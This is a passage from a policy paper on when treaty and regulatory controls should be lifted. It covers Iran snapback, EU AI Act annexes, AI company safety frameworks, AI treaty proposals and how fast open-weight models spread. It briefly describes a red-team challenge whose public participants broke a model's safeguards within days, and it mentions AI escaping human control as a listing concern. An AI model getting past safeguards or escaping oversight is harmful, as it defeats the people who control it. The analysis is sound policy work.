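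The snapback restored the sanctions on paper but not the means of enforcing them. The committee overseeing the sanctions decides by consensus, even on its agenda, so Russia or China can stop it from acting. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) reports that the Council never approved the members of the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it. A week earlier they had opposed reactivating the committee, as Massoud reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Russia still maintains that Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

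Drafters of a future clause could avoid much of this by making the inspectors, their budget and their reporting duties return with the control. They should also state whether a party has to complete any other procedure first. Both changes would help because a reversed vote prevents a veto only on the question it decides.

### How reversion changes the threshold

Under the basic threshold, the parties should lift a control only if the chance *q* that the hazard remains is below *K* / (*K* + *L*). Suppose that reversion would save a share *r* of the loss from lifting wrongly. The loss falls from *L* to *L*(1 − *r*), and lifting is the better choice when

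*q* < *K* / (*K* + *L*(1 − *r*))

With *K* = 1, *L* = 49 and *r* = 0.8, the remaining loss is 9.8 and the threshold is 1/10.8, or about 9%, compared with 2% without reversion.

| Share of the loss that reversion saves (*r*) | Highest acceptable chance that the hazard remains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | 9.3% |
| 0.9 | 16.9% |
| 0.95 | 29.0% |

A mediocre reversion clause changes the threshold little. A clause that saves half the loss does not quite double it, and most of the benefit comes when *r* is close to 1. That is difficult to achieve because someone must notice that the condition has failed, the judge must act, and most of the damage must still lie ahead when the control returns. Roughly, *r* is the product of the chance of detection, the chance of action and the share of the loss still avoidable. If each is 90%, *r* is about 0.73 and the threshold is 7%. If each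 is 70%, *r* is about 0.34 and the threshold is 3%.

False alarms have a cost too. Suppose the hazard really has gone, but a share *f* of the benefit of lifting is lost because the control sometimes returns by mistake. The threshold becomes

*q* < *K*(1 − *f*) / (*K*(1 − *f*) + *L*(1 − *r*))

With *f* = 0.2 and the other figures unchanged, it falls from about 9% to 7.5%. In this example, false alarms reduce the benefit of reversion but leave most of it. A sensitive trigger is therefore worth having when wrongly lifting the control would do far more harm than wrongly keeping it.

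### Slow detection

If the damage from a mistaken downgrade would build up evenly over ten years, restoring the control after two years prevents 80% of it. Restoring it after five years prevents only half, and the threshold drops from about 9% to about 4%. A return to Appendix I could easily be that slow, because someone has to discover the problem, the Secretariat has to try to solve it, and the parties have to wait for the next conference.

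Sometimes nobody can check whether the condition is met. UN inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. They put the stockpile at 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. To guard against this, the parties can make monitoring itself a condition, so that the control returns if inspections stop or reports do not arrive. The country that benefits from the downgrade then has a reason to keep allowing inspections and sending reports, although it could lose the benefit through no fault of its own, for example if a war keeps inspectors out.

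### Reluctance to trigger it

France told the Council that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019, but the Europeans did not give notice until six years later, 51 days before the resolution was due to expire. When they opened the dispute procedure in 2020, press reports suggested that they were trying to save the agreement, and they soon extended the first stage without a deadline. They may have been right to wait, since a threat gives a government no leverage once it has been carried out. But a snapback that governments delay for six years does little to limit the damage during those years.

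One reason for their reluctance was probably that the snapback could only be applied in full. The CITES annotations on elephants and saiga are more flexible because the Standing Committee can stop part of a trade without ending all of it. Time-limited quotas avoid the problem altogether because they expire without anyone having to allege a violation.

Letting any single party trigger reversion also helps, but it gives every party a threat to use in unrelated disputes and can lead to arguments about who counts as a party. In 2020 the United States claimed it could start the snapback even though it had left the Iran agreement in 2018, and European governments disagreed.

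### Irreversible release

Reversing a downgrade achieves least when the downgrade has released something that nobody can take back. The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Suppose a future treaty listed a type of model and later allowed developers to publish the weights, provided that no serious misuse followed. If it did follow, the parties could forbid further publication but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

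Restoring the control might still prevent the release of more capable versions, so *r* would not be exactly zero. If *r* were 0.05, the threshold would be 2.1%, hardly higher than with no reversion clause. The parties can limit the damage from a sale of ivory or saiga horn by capping how much a country may sell, but a cap would not help with a model's weights, because one published copy is enough to make any number of others.

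A treaty could allow a reversible step first. Developers might offer the model over the internet from their own servers, under monitoring, so that they could withdraw access if the condition failed. Restoring the control might prevent a large share of the loss, so the parties could accept a higher chance that the hazard remained. They should decide separately and later whether to allow publication of the weights, using the threshold for a control they cannot restore. Even the reversible step would carry some permanent risk, because users would keep whatever the model had already produced for them and a thief might copy the weights.

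## Removal rules in AI law, company frameworks and treaty proposals

No treaty yet lists AI capabilities. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, sets out principles and has no control schedule. In November 2026 Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact", which it hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives the compact's four guardrails, which cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI out of the wrong hands, but none of them is a control list. Rules for removing an AI item therefore exist only in domestic and EU law, company policies and proposals. Some of these rules release a single item, while others loosen or end a whole agreement.

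### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the EU AI Act is the closest thing in law to a control schedule for AI. It lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and providers of these systems must manage the risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Article 7 lets the European Commission change the annex by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within a few months.

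To add a use, the Commission must find that it falls within an area the annex already covers and that its risk is "equivalent to, or greater than" that of the systems already listed, in the wording reproduced in RGPD's *Article 7*. Under Article 7(3), the Commission can remove a system only if it no longer poses any significant risk to fundamental rights, health or safety, and if the deletion does not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

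These tests leave a gap. Suppose officials score risks from 0 to 10, all listed uses score about 6, and any score above 2 is significant. A listed use whose risk fell from 6 to 4 would stay on the list, but the Commission could not add an unlisted use that scored 4. The gap favors keeping the list as it is, much as a two-thirds rule does, so it does not by itself make the list grow.

The second condition can work as a counterfactual test. If a use is safe only because providers comply with the Act, removing it from the list would lower the level of protection, so the Commission would have to keep it there. In judging the risk, the Commission must also consider how widely people use the system, what harm it has already done, and whether other EU laws prevent or remedy that harm. Wide use counts towards the risk, so under this Act it is more likely to keep an item on the list than to get it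 removed.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires the Commission to assess every year whether the annex needs amending. Unlike the CITES committees, the Commission can act on its own finding. But nobody has yet tested the removal rule, because amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses until 2 December 2027.

The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes those amendments as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. Schaefer (2026), in *Why the EU rewrote its landmark AI law*, reports that they also took industrial applications out of the high-risk requirements altogether. AI in industrial products comes mostly under a separate annex that Article 7 does not cover, so the legislators did not have to meet that article's two conditions.

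In the recitals of the amending regulation, as published by EUR-Lex, the legislators expressed concern about overlapping rules and noted that product laws may already give the same protection or better. This reasoning is close to the second condition of Article 7(3), and it may well be right. However, the legislators removed these products before the high-risk rules had applied to anyone, so they had no evidence of what the rules would have added.

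### Releasing one model, or many at once

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

Under Article 52(5), the provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it, though the Commission may decline. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The provider must wait six months after the designation before asking, and another six months after each refusal. Like the Rotterdam Convention's rule on new information, the requirement for new reasons doesn't help if the original evidence was misjudged. But the company that bears the burden can make the request itself, whereas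 a chemical manufacturer needs a government to make its case.

Changing the threshold affects many models at once. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, the presumption would no longer apply to any model in between, even though nobody had examined those models individually.

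California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess every year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. The department can only recommend changes, so the definitions stay in force unless the legislature amends them. A yearly review may also be too slow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites Heim and Koessler, who think regulators may need to revise computing thresholds every couple of months.

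### A control on model weights that lasted four months

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of AI chips that also controlled the weights of some AI models for the first time. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

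The department objected that the rule would stifle American innovation, burden companies and offend the many countries it had placed in a second tier. The ground for removal here is that the control does more harm than good. That might be correct, but it is separate from whether the weights had become any less dangerous to export. The department did not have to address that question because the rule contained no criteria for ending the control on weights. The objections were mainly to the provisions on chips and countries, and the entry for weights was dropped along with the rest.

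The geospatial software described earlier was also an AI item that came off a US control list. Exporters knew the end date of that control in advance, and the agency had to explain each extension. A new administration ended the control discussed here before anyone could observe its effects. A treaty would make such a quick reversal harder, because one government could not delete the entry for everyone.

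### How companies drop a category or relax its safeguards

Many AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy that names the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one requires. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion. The April 2025 revision dropped persuasion and tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as forbidding customers to use its models for political campaigning.

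The revision also introduced five criteria for a tracked category. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion fits the last criterion poorly, because its harms would probably build up slowly and leave time to respond. OpenAI therefore had a stated test for the removal, which most treaties lack, but it wrote and applied that test in the same document, with no outside body able to object. OpenAI also downgraded nuclear and radiological risks to a weaker tier of "research categories".

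In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own. The two companies were probably applying different criteria to much the same evidence, so others can learn little about a hazard from a company's decision to drop it unless they also accept that company's criteria.

Some frameworks let a company relax safeguards without dropping the category. OpenAI's 2025 version allows this if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy once had a similar clause. The February 2026 rewrite went further and dropped a promise to pause training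 if safeguards fell behind, partly because a pause by one company would achieve little while others continued training.

These clauses rest on the reasoning that strict safeguards at one company prevent little harm if criminals can use another company's model. This is an argument from ubiquity, but one careless rival is enough for it to apply. It also encourages a spiral in which each company justifies relaxing its safeguards by citing the last one that did. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's slows this spiral but does not stop it, since a company can lower its own standards and still remain slightly better than a rival whose standards keep falling.

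SB 53 now requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, but outsiders can check whether the stated reason is true. The treaties in the earlier sections impose no general duty to give reasons for changes.

### Treaty proposals that could release a single item

Most proposals for an AI treaty would limit the computation used in training instead of listing capabilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed and includes draft articles. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI much more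 capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they can do so safely.

The draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier, and this part does work like a control schedule. A technical body sorts restricted research into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research. The body can move the boundary between them or redefine what is restricted when conditions change. Researchers and organisations can request such changes themselves, whereas under CITES and the drug conventions they would need a government or WHO to act for them. The draft sets no criteria for granting these requests.

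The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues makes restrictions faster to tighten than to loosen. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can immediately change a threshold or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approves it. In practice, this fast route isn't available for loosening, because delaying it would rarely pose a security risk. Either country can also veto loosening. Scher and colleagues regard this as a strength that protects the agreement from short-term pressure, but either country could also use its veto to keep an unnecessary restriction in place for commercial or strategic reasons.

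The thresholds would probably fall, whereas governments raise Wassenaar's performance limits because ordinary computers overtake them. Better algorithms let AI developers reach the same capability with less computation, and the amount needed has historically fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years, well below the ban threshold. The research restrictions are meant to slow this trend. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, likewise proposes a yearly review of the thresholds and expects them to fall. Under either draft, leaving a threshold unchanged would gradually permit more capable systems without a vote.

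Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which government AI safety institutes would test each model above a computing threshold. States would have to pause development of that model if the institutes judged its risk unacceptable. The proposal has no separate rule for ending a pause. Presumably a pause would end when the developer convinced the institutes, perhaps with a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are below an agreed level. The paper quotes the UK's institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, so convincing them could be hard. If the institutes insisted on more certainty than their tests can provide, a pause could last indefinitely.

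### When a whole agreement would relax or end

Miotti's draft includes an explicit rule under which an international agency could lift the cap on "compelling evidence" that the agency can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. This wording has two problems. The evidence concerns the agency's own abilities, but lifting the cap would free every developer from it, including careless ones. The draft also separately bans human-level AI and superintelligence at any scale, and the lifting clause does not mention that ban, so the ban would apparently stay in force after the cap was lifted.

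Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their restrictions:

- a strong field of research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), with years of success at solving such problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution

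Governments might add other conditions, such as ones on unemployment or concentration of power. The four conditions appear only in the discussion, not in the draft articles, which make the agreement unlimited in duration with a review conference every three years. A government that believed all four had been met could not invoke any provision and would have to persuade the whole Executive Council.

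This is normal for treaties. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol on ozone. None has criteria for ending the agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly cover a state that wants to leave before then. Such withdrawal clauses cannot replace a removal rule, because they free one state and leave the controls in force for the rest.

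Finke then grades seven kinds of condition for relaxing a limit on training computation against four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks the real risk, even when companies or governments try to game it. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the condition has been met. The other two are how much freedom states keep and how well similar conditions have worked in past treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the agreement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
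|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

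The grades are one researcher's judgement, and some are debatable. The absence of incidents gets a high grade for verifiability, although Finke acknowledges that it can be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused a harm. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage incidents. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so a condition of no incidents might never be met. Even a period without incidents would mainly be evidence that AI was safe while the limits applied.

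Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope, scores high for accuracy, the criterion to which Finke gives the most weight. But such progress is hard to define as a treaty condition. One possible condition is that a capable model produces no harmful output when skilled testers attack it. Finke describes a test of this kind in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that required only the first test could have relaxed its limits even though the safeguards could still be broken.

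Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions for relaxing the limits until later. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its parties to research before they agreed on binding limits, although Finke's proposal would set the limits first.

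The advantage is that governments would write the conditions when they knew more. But the table has no grade for this option's accuracy or verifiability, because both depend on conditions that nobody has written yet. The deadline is also risky, because a state that wanted the limits gone could hold out until they lapsed. To address this, Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties decide.

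Scher and colleagues would also object to the length. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but think it might not be enough, since nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They therefore want governments to prepare for a long halt, which leaders could cut short, and their agreement has no end date. If losing control of superintelligence would be as irreversible as they fear, having no end date is the better default. The agreement would still be safer with a written test for release, because without one the halt could continue after the reasons for it are gone.

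The two proposals also differ over withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave on four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Few states would leave on those terms, but a government that doubted the risks might refuse to join.

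A list of restricted capabilities, such as the ability to replicate without human help or to carry out cyberattacks, would avoid some of the errors of a computing limit, but it would still need a rule for removing each entry. Even a perfectly measured capability can become less dangerous as defences improve, and controlling it can become pointless once everyone has it. Finke is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that restrictions based directly on capabilities might not need relaxation conditions because they would capture the danger itself and not a proxy for it.

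## Ubiquity as a ground for removal

Controlling a ubiquitous item can be pointless, because the people governments want to stop can easily get it without permission. Governments have relaxed export controls on computers, thermal cameras and encryption partly for this reason. However, they keep very common drugs listed under the drug conventions.

### What people mean by ubiquity

People may call an item ubiquitous because many actors have it, because nobody can control it, or because it has many lawful uses. These conditions often occur together, but not always. Many people use heroin, which has hardly any lawful uses. Hospitals use morphine every day, but governments can still largely control who gets it. When a developer publishes the weights of an AI model, only a few people may have a copy on the first day, but nobody can stop others from downloading it.

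When an item has more lawful users, controlling it burdens more people, but this does not make the control ineffective. Wide possession does not prove that a control has failed, either. If every large bank has a piece of software and criminals do not, the control is still working. A control fails when the people it targets can get the item at similar quality and at a price they can pay.

### The argument step by step

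1. A control prevents harm by keeping an item from certain actors.
2. Those actors can now get the item anyway.
3. So the control no longer prevents any harm.
4. The control still has costs.
5. So the parties should end it.

Step 1 leaves out other benefits of a listing. Governments share information about listed items, and prosecutors can charge someone for supplying one without proving that it hurt anybody. Companies also learn from a listing that states agree the item is dangerous. These benefits can remain after the control no longer prevents access, but the parties may be able to get them with a less burdensome control. If only monitoring is still useful, they can move the item to a tier that requires only record-keeping.

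Step 2 may be true only of people with unusual skills. *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (Evans, 2009) describes how two engineers built a high-performance computer for NASA in 1994 by linking 16 ordinary machines over a standard network. Anyone could buy the parts, but making such a cluster useful took specially written software that was unfamiliar to most programmers. Until easier software appeared, by the early 2000s, a government could fairly say that the capability was not ubiquitous even though the parts were.

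Step 3 follows only if the item is as easy to get without permission as with it. A control that many people can evade may still raise the item's price, delay them or limit how much they can get. Evans points out that even after clusters became common, buyers could not simply order a powerful computer from one supplier.

Whether such a leaky control is worth keeping depends on the stakes. Let *H* be the expected yearly harm if there were no control, *d* the share of that harm which the control still prevents, and *C* the yearly cost of the control. The control is worth keeping if

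*dH* > *C*, or *d* > *C* / *H*

If the harm would be ten times the cost of the control, the control has to prevent more than 10% of the harm to be worth keeping. If the harm would be 1,000 times the cost, preventing just over 0.1% is enough. Evidence that most people can get around a control is therefore a good reason to lift it when the harm is modest, but a poor one when the harm could be catastrophic.

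Step 4 is usually true, and sometimes the control itself helps the item spread. Evans gives the example of India, which developed its own supercomputer after the United States delayed the sale of a Cray. American industry lost a sale and gained a competitor that did not have to follow the export rules.

### Computers and the rising limit

Ubiquity has a formal place in the Wassenaar Arrangement. To go on its dual-use list, an item must be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) adds four criteria that governments should consider:

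- whether the item is available from countries outside the arrangement
- whether governments can control its export effectively
- whether they can specify it clearly and objectively
- whether another regime already controls it

The availability and controllability criteria both support the argument for removing an item because it is ubiquitous. However, they set no level of availability at which an item should be removed from the list, so governments can agree that an item is easy to buy and still disagree about removing it.

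Computers are the longest-running example. COCOM, Wassenaar's predecessor, controlled all digital computers until 1969 and then began to set performance limits. Its lowest limit for complete systems rose from 6.5 million bits per second in 1989 to 275 million by March 1991. According to Evans, governments had based the limits on what the Soviet Union could build for itself, but after the Cold War they looked at what ordinary shops were selling.

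Later in 1991 COCOM switched to a new measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and set the limit at 12.5. By 2002, under Wassenaar, the limit had reached 190,000, a 15,200-fold increase that amounts to a doubling every nine to ten months. Evans puts the doubling time of computing power at 18 to 24 months, which would give at most about a 160-fold increase over the same period. Faster processors explain only part of the change. Buyers could also link cheap machines together, and governments had probably become more willing to sell.

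Changing the limit took two years or more, so negotiators had to guess how fast ordinary computers would be by then. In 2005 they replaced MTOPS with a different measure and set the limit at 0.75 trillion operations per second. They accepted that this limit would stop only the most blatant attempts to buy a high-performance system. They also relied more on controlling the software and know-how for building powerful machines. In 2002 these controls applied from 28,000 MTOPS upward, far below the hardware limit at the time.

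Powerful computers had clear military uses, but controlling the hardware had become impractical. They are an unusually good example of a control being relaxed because of ubiquity, although they were never removed from the list.

A US defence official told Evans that falling prices would turn out to best explain why items come off the list. Price is not one of the formal criteria, and the official noted that some cheap components, such as analogue-to-digital converters, were still listed. A falling price is a useful warning that a control may be failing, but not proof that it has failed.

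### Encryption and thermal cameras

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In December 1998 the Wassenaar states released mass-market encryption products with keys of up to 64 bits from control. In December 2000 they dropped the key-length limit for these products, but kept other strong encryption on the list. To qualify, a product must be on general sale to the public. Customers must be able to install it without substantial help from the supplier, and must not be able to change its encryption easily. Officials can check most of this from a shop's catalogue and the product's manual, so the exemption is a practical test of ubiquity.

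The old limits on encryption failed to keep it from determined buyers, but they also did harm, because banks and online shops needed strong encryption and it made the people who used it safer. The case therefore does not show that ubiquity alone would have been enough to justify the change.

Soldiers use thermal cameras at night, but firefighters use them too, and shops use them to count customers. In 2004 the United States wanted broad controls on the sensors inside them. A former British official, who accepted that they had a military use, told Evans it was "stupid to control the bottom end of the market". The governments eventually exempted cameras that produce no more than nine frames per second, because movement is hard to follow at that speed. The limit was a compromise, since the Americans had wanted five and others had wanted 30, the normal rate for video. It freed many civilian products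 from control but not the best military ones.

### Why common drugs stay listed

The drug conventions have no availability criterion like Wassenaar's. WHO's committee treated widespread cannabis use and rising cocaine production as evidence of the size of the problem, not as reasons to give up the controls.

The two approaches are more consistent than they look. The harm from a drug grows with the number of people who use it, so controlling it can do some good by making it more expensive or harder to find, even if most people who want it can still get it. Export controls are often aimed at a few governments or armed groups, and refusing to sell to one of them achieves little once it has found another supplier.

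AI capabilities could resemble either case. Automated fraud is more like drug use, because each additional fraudster finds more victims and even a small obstacle may deter some fraudsters. Help with building a biological weapon is closer to the export control case, because one capable group could cause a disaster. A control that stops everyone except that group has failed, although stopping any other group still lowers the risk.

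The drug schedules show that governments tolerate leaky controls, not that the controls are worth their cost.

### How quickly AI capabilities spread

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas developers offer closed models only through their own services. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is a rough guide to how long only a few companies control a capability.

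The UK's AI Security Institute measured this lag for cyberattack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. On short tasks, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against company networks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives similar figures for a newer version of the same model. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

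*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models have a much longer lag on tests with private questions than on public ones. It suggests that this is because their developers may train on the public questions or tune the models to do well on them. If so, public scores exaggerate how far a capability has spread.

| Source | Area tested | Lag of open-weight models |
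|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 months |

The sources disagree about the trend. AISI found that the lag in cyber skills had narrowed from 6–10 months during most of 2025, while the benchmark analysis found that the general lag had been growing since January 2025. All these figures measure the age of the abilities that open models have just matched, so they don't predict when those models will match today's best.

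A model that is free to download may still be hard to run. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But this barrier may not last, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year. People can also rent access to larger models from any company that hosts them.

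The price of using a given level of AI ability is also falling. Epoch AI found that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, and by a factor of 40 a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about 63 cents in two years, or about $12 at the slowest rate. The steepest falls were recent and may not continue, but even the slowest rate would soon remove price as an obstacle for most users.

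Developers can also copy abilities through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This requires access to the answers but not to the weights, so a treaty that only stopped the export or theft of weights would not prevent it. Distillation also makes the lag harder to interpret, because companies were selling access to their best models throughout the period these studies cover. If a listing had kept a capability off the market, imitators would have had less to learn from, and the lag might have been longer.

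### How soon a listing could become empty

Adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Suppose a treaty listed an AI capability three years after it first appeared, and open-weight models matched it after four to ten months. The capability would then be available to download for 26 to 32 months before the listing took effect. To avoid this, the parties would have to list capabilities in advance or have a fast provisional procedure.

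The measured lags reflect what companies are free to do now. A listing that bound every leading developer would last longer, because publishing a model with the capability would be a breach. But if the computation needed to train a model to a given level kept falling by two-thirds a year, it would drop to a hundredth in a little over four years, and many more organisations could train such a model, including some outside the treaty. A listing might therefore lose most of its effect within months if some leading developers stayed out, and within several years if they all joined.

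AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders who already have the best closed models can strengthen their systems. A listing that added even six months to that lag could be worth having if defenders used the time.

### Raising the threshold instead

If a capability comes in degrees, the parties can stop controlling the level that is already everywhere and keep the control on anything above it. AISI sorts its short cyber tasks into four levels, from technically minded beginner to expert. If open-weight models could reliably do everything below expert level, a treaty could limit its listing to expert-level ability. Deleting the whole category would also remove controls on future models much more dangerous than anything already available.

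A higher threshold works less well when the danger does not come in degrees. If a model can give complete and usable instructions for a weapon, there may be no lower level of capability that is harmless to release.

The parties should also avoid tying the threshold automatically to the best open-weight model. With a lag of seven months, each capability would leave the list about seven months after it first appeared, however dangerous it was. Under a better rule, wide availability would be a reason to reconsider the threshold, and the parties would judge how much harm the control still prevented.

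An automatic rule would also reward whoever spread the capability. A company that disliked a control could free itself and all its competitors from it by publishing a model. Some companies' safety frameworks similarly let them relax safeguards after a rival's release. Existing policy may already favour open release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models does not so far cover open-source ones.

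Wassenaar's criterion partly avoids this problem because it covers only availability outside the participating states, so members cannot justify removing an item by exporting it themselves. An AI treaty's criterion could similarly exclude models that members had released in breach of the rules. But those copies would still exist, and if the control no longer prevented enough harm to warrant the restriction, keeping it would mainly burden the developers who had complied. It would be better to lift the control and punish the breach separately, for example by barring the company responsible from selling the capability for several years.

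## Mature defences as a ground for removal

Mature defences can justify removing an item even if the control still works, but supporters of removal have to show that the defences are good enough. Cybersecurity is the best available test of this argument because AI models became very good at finding software flaws during 2026, and both attackers and defenders can use these models.

### What makes a defence mature

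A mature defence has high coverage, effectiveness and durability. Coverage is the share of potential harm that would fall on people who have the defence. Effectiveness is the share of that harm that the defence prevents. Durability is how long the defence keeps working as attackers adapt and budgets change.

Coverage is easy to overestimate, because a defence can exist without protecting the people who need it. Suppose a software company releases a patch to fix a flaw, and 90% of its customers install it. If the other 10% include hospitals and power companies that would suffer half of the total harm, coverage is only 50%.

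The earlier rule for leaky controls, *dH* > *C*, compares the harm a control prevents (a share *d* of the yearly harm *H*) with its yearly cost *C*. If *c* is the coverage of the defence and *e* its effectiveness, the defence prevents a share *ce* of the harm, and the control is worth keeping only if

*dH*(1 − *ce*) > *C*

Suppose *c* and *e* are both 90%, so that the defence prevents 81% of the harm, and the control prevents half of the rest. If *H* is ten times *C*, the control prevents harm worth 0.95*C*, slightly less than it costs, and the parties should lift it. If *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the control prevents harm worth 95*C* and is well worth keeping. The defence would then have to prevent more than 99.8% of the harm to justify lifting the control.

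### The argument for removal

1. The parties listed a capability because attackers could do more harm with it than existing defences could prevent.
2. Defences have since caught up.
3. They will stay caught up after the control ends.
4. So the parties can remove the capability from the list.

Mature defences do not address the reason for every listing. If the parties listed a capability because an AI system might use it to escape human control, better protection against hackers would not answer that concern. One capability can also threaten several kinds of target. A model that finds flaws in web browsers may also find them in the control systems of power stations, and the defences for browsers could mature years earlier. As with coca leaf, supporters of removal have to answer every reason the parties had for the listing.

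### Adapting to a capability

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes limiting a capability's development or spread from adapting to it, which means reducing the harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. People can avoid harmful use by making it harder or more costly, defend against it so that attacks fail, or remedy the damage afterwards. Backup power in a hospital is a remedy, because it limits the harm from a successful attack on the electricity grid. A mature defence can therefore include measures that hinder misuse or limit its damage, as well as patches.

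Under this definition, the counterfactual test requires the parties to know how well defences would cope if the capability spread further, because removing a listing would let it do so. Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on capabilities to become less practical as training gets cheaper, but they do not assume that adaptation will happen by itself. They note that measures against smoking took decades to implement after people widely understood the harm.

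In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner (2025) calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner takes the danger of catastrophic misuse seriously, but argues that governments could not keep a fixed level of capability from terrorists indefinitely without increasingly intrusive controls, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. Short delays are still worthwhile because they lengthen the buffer.

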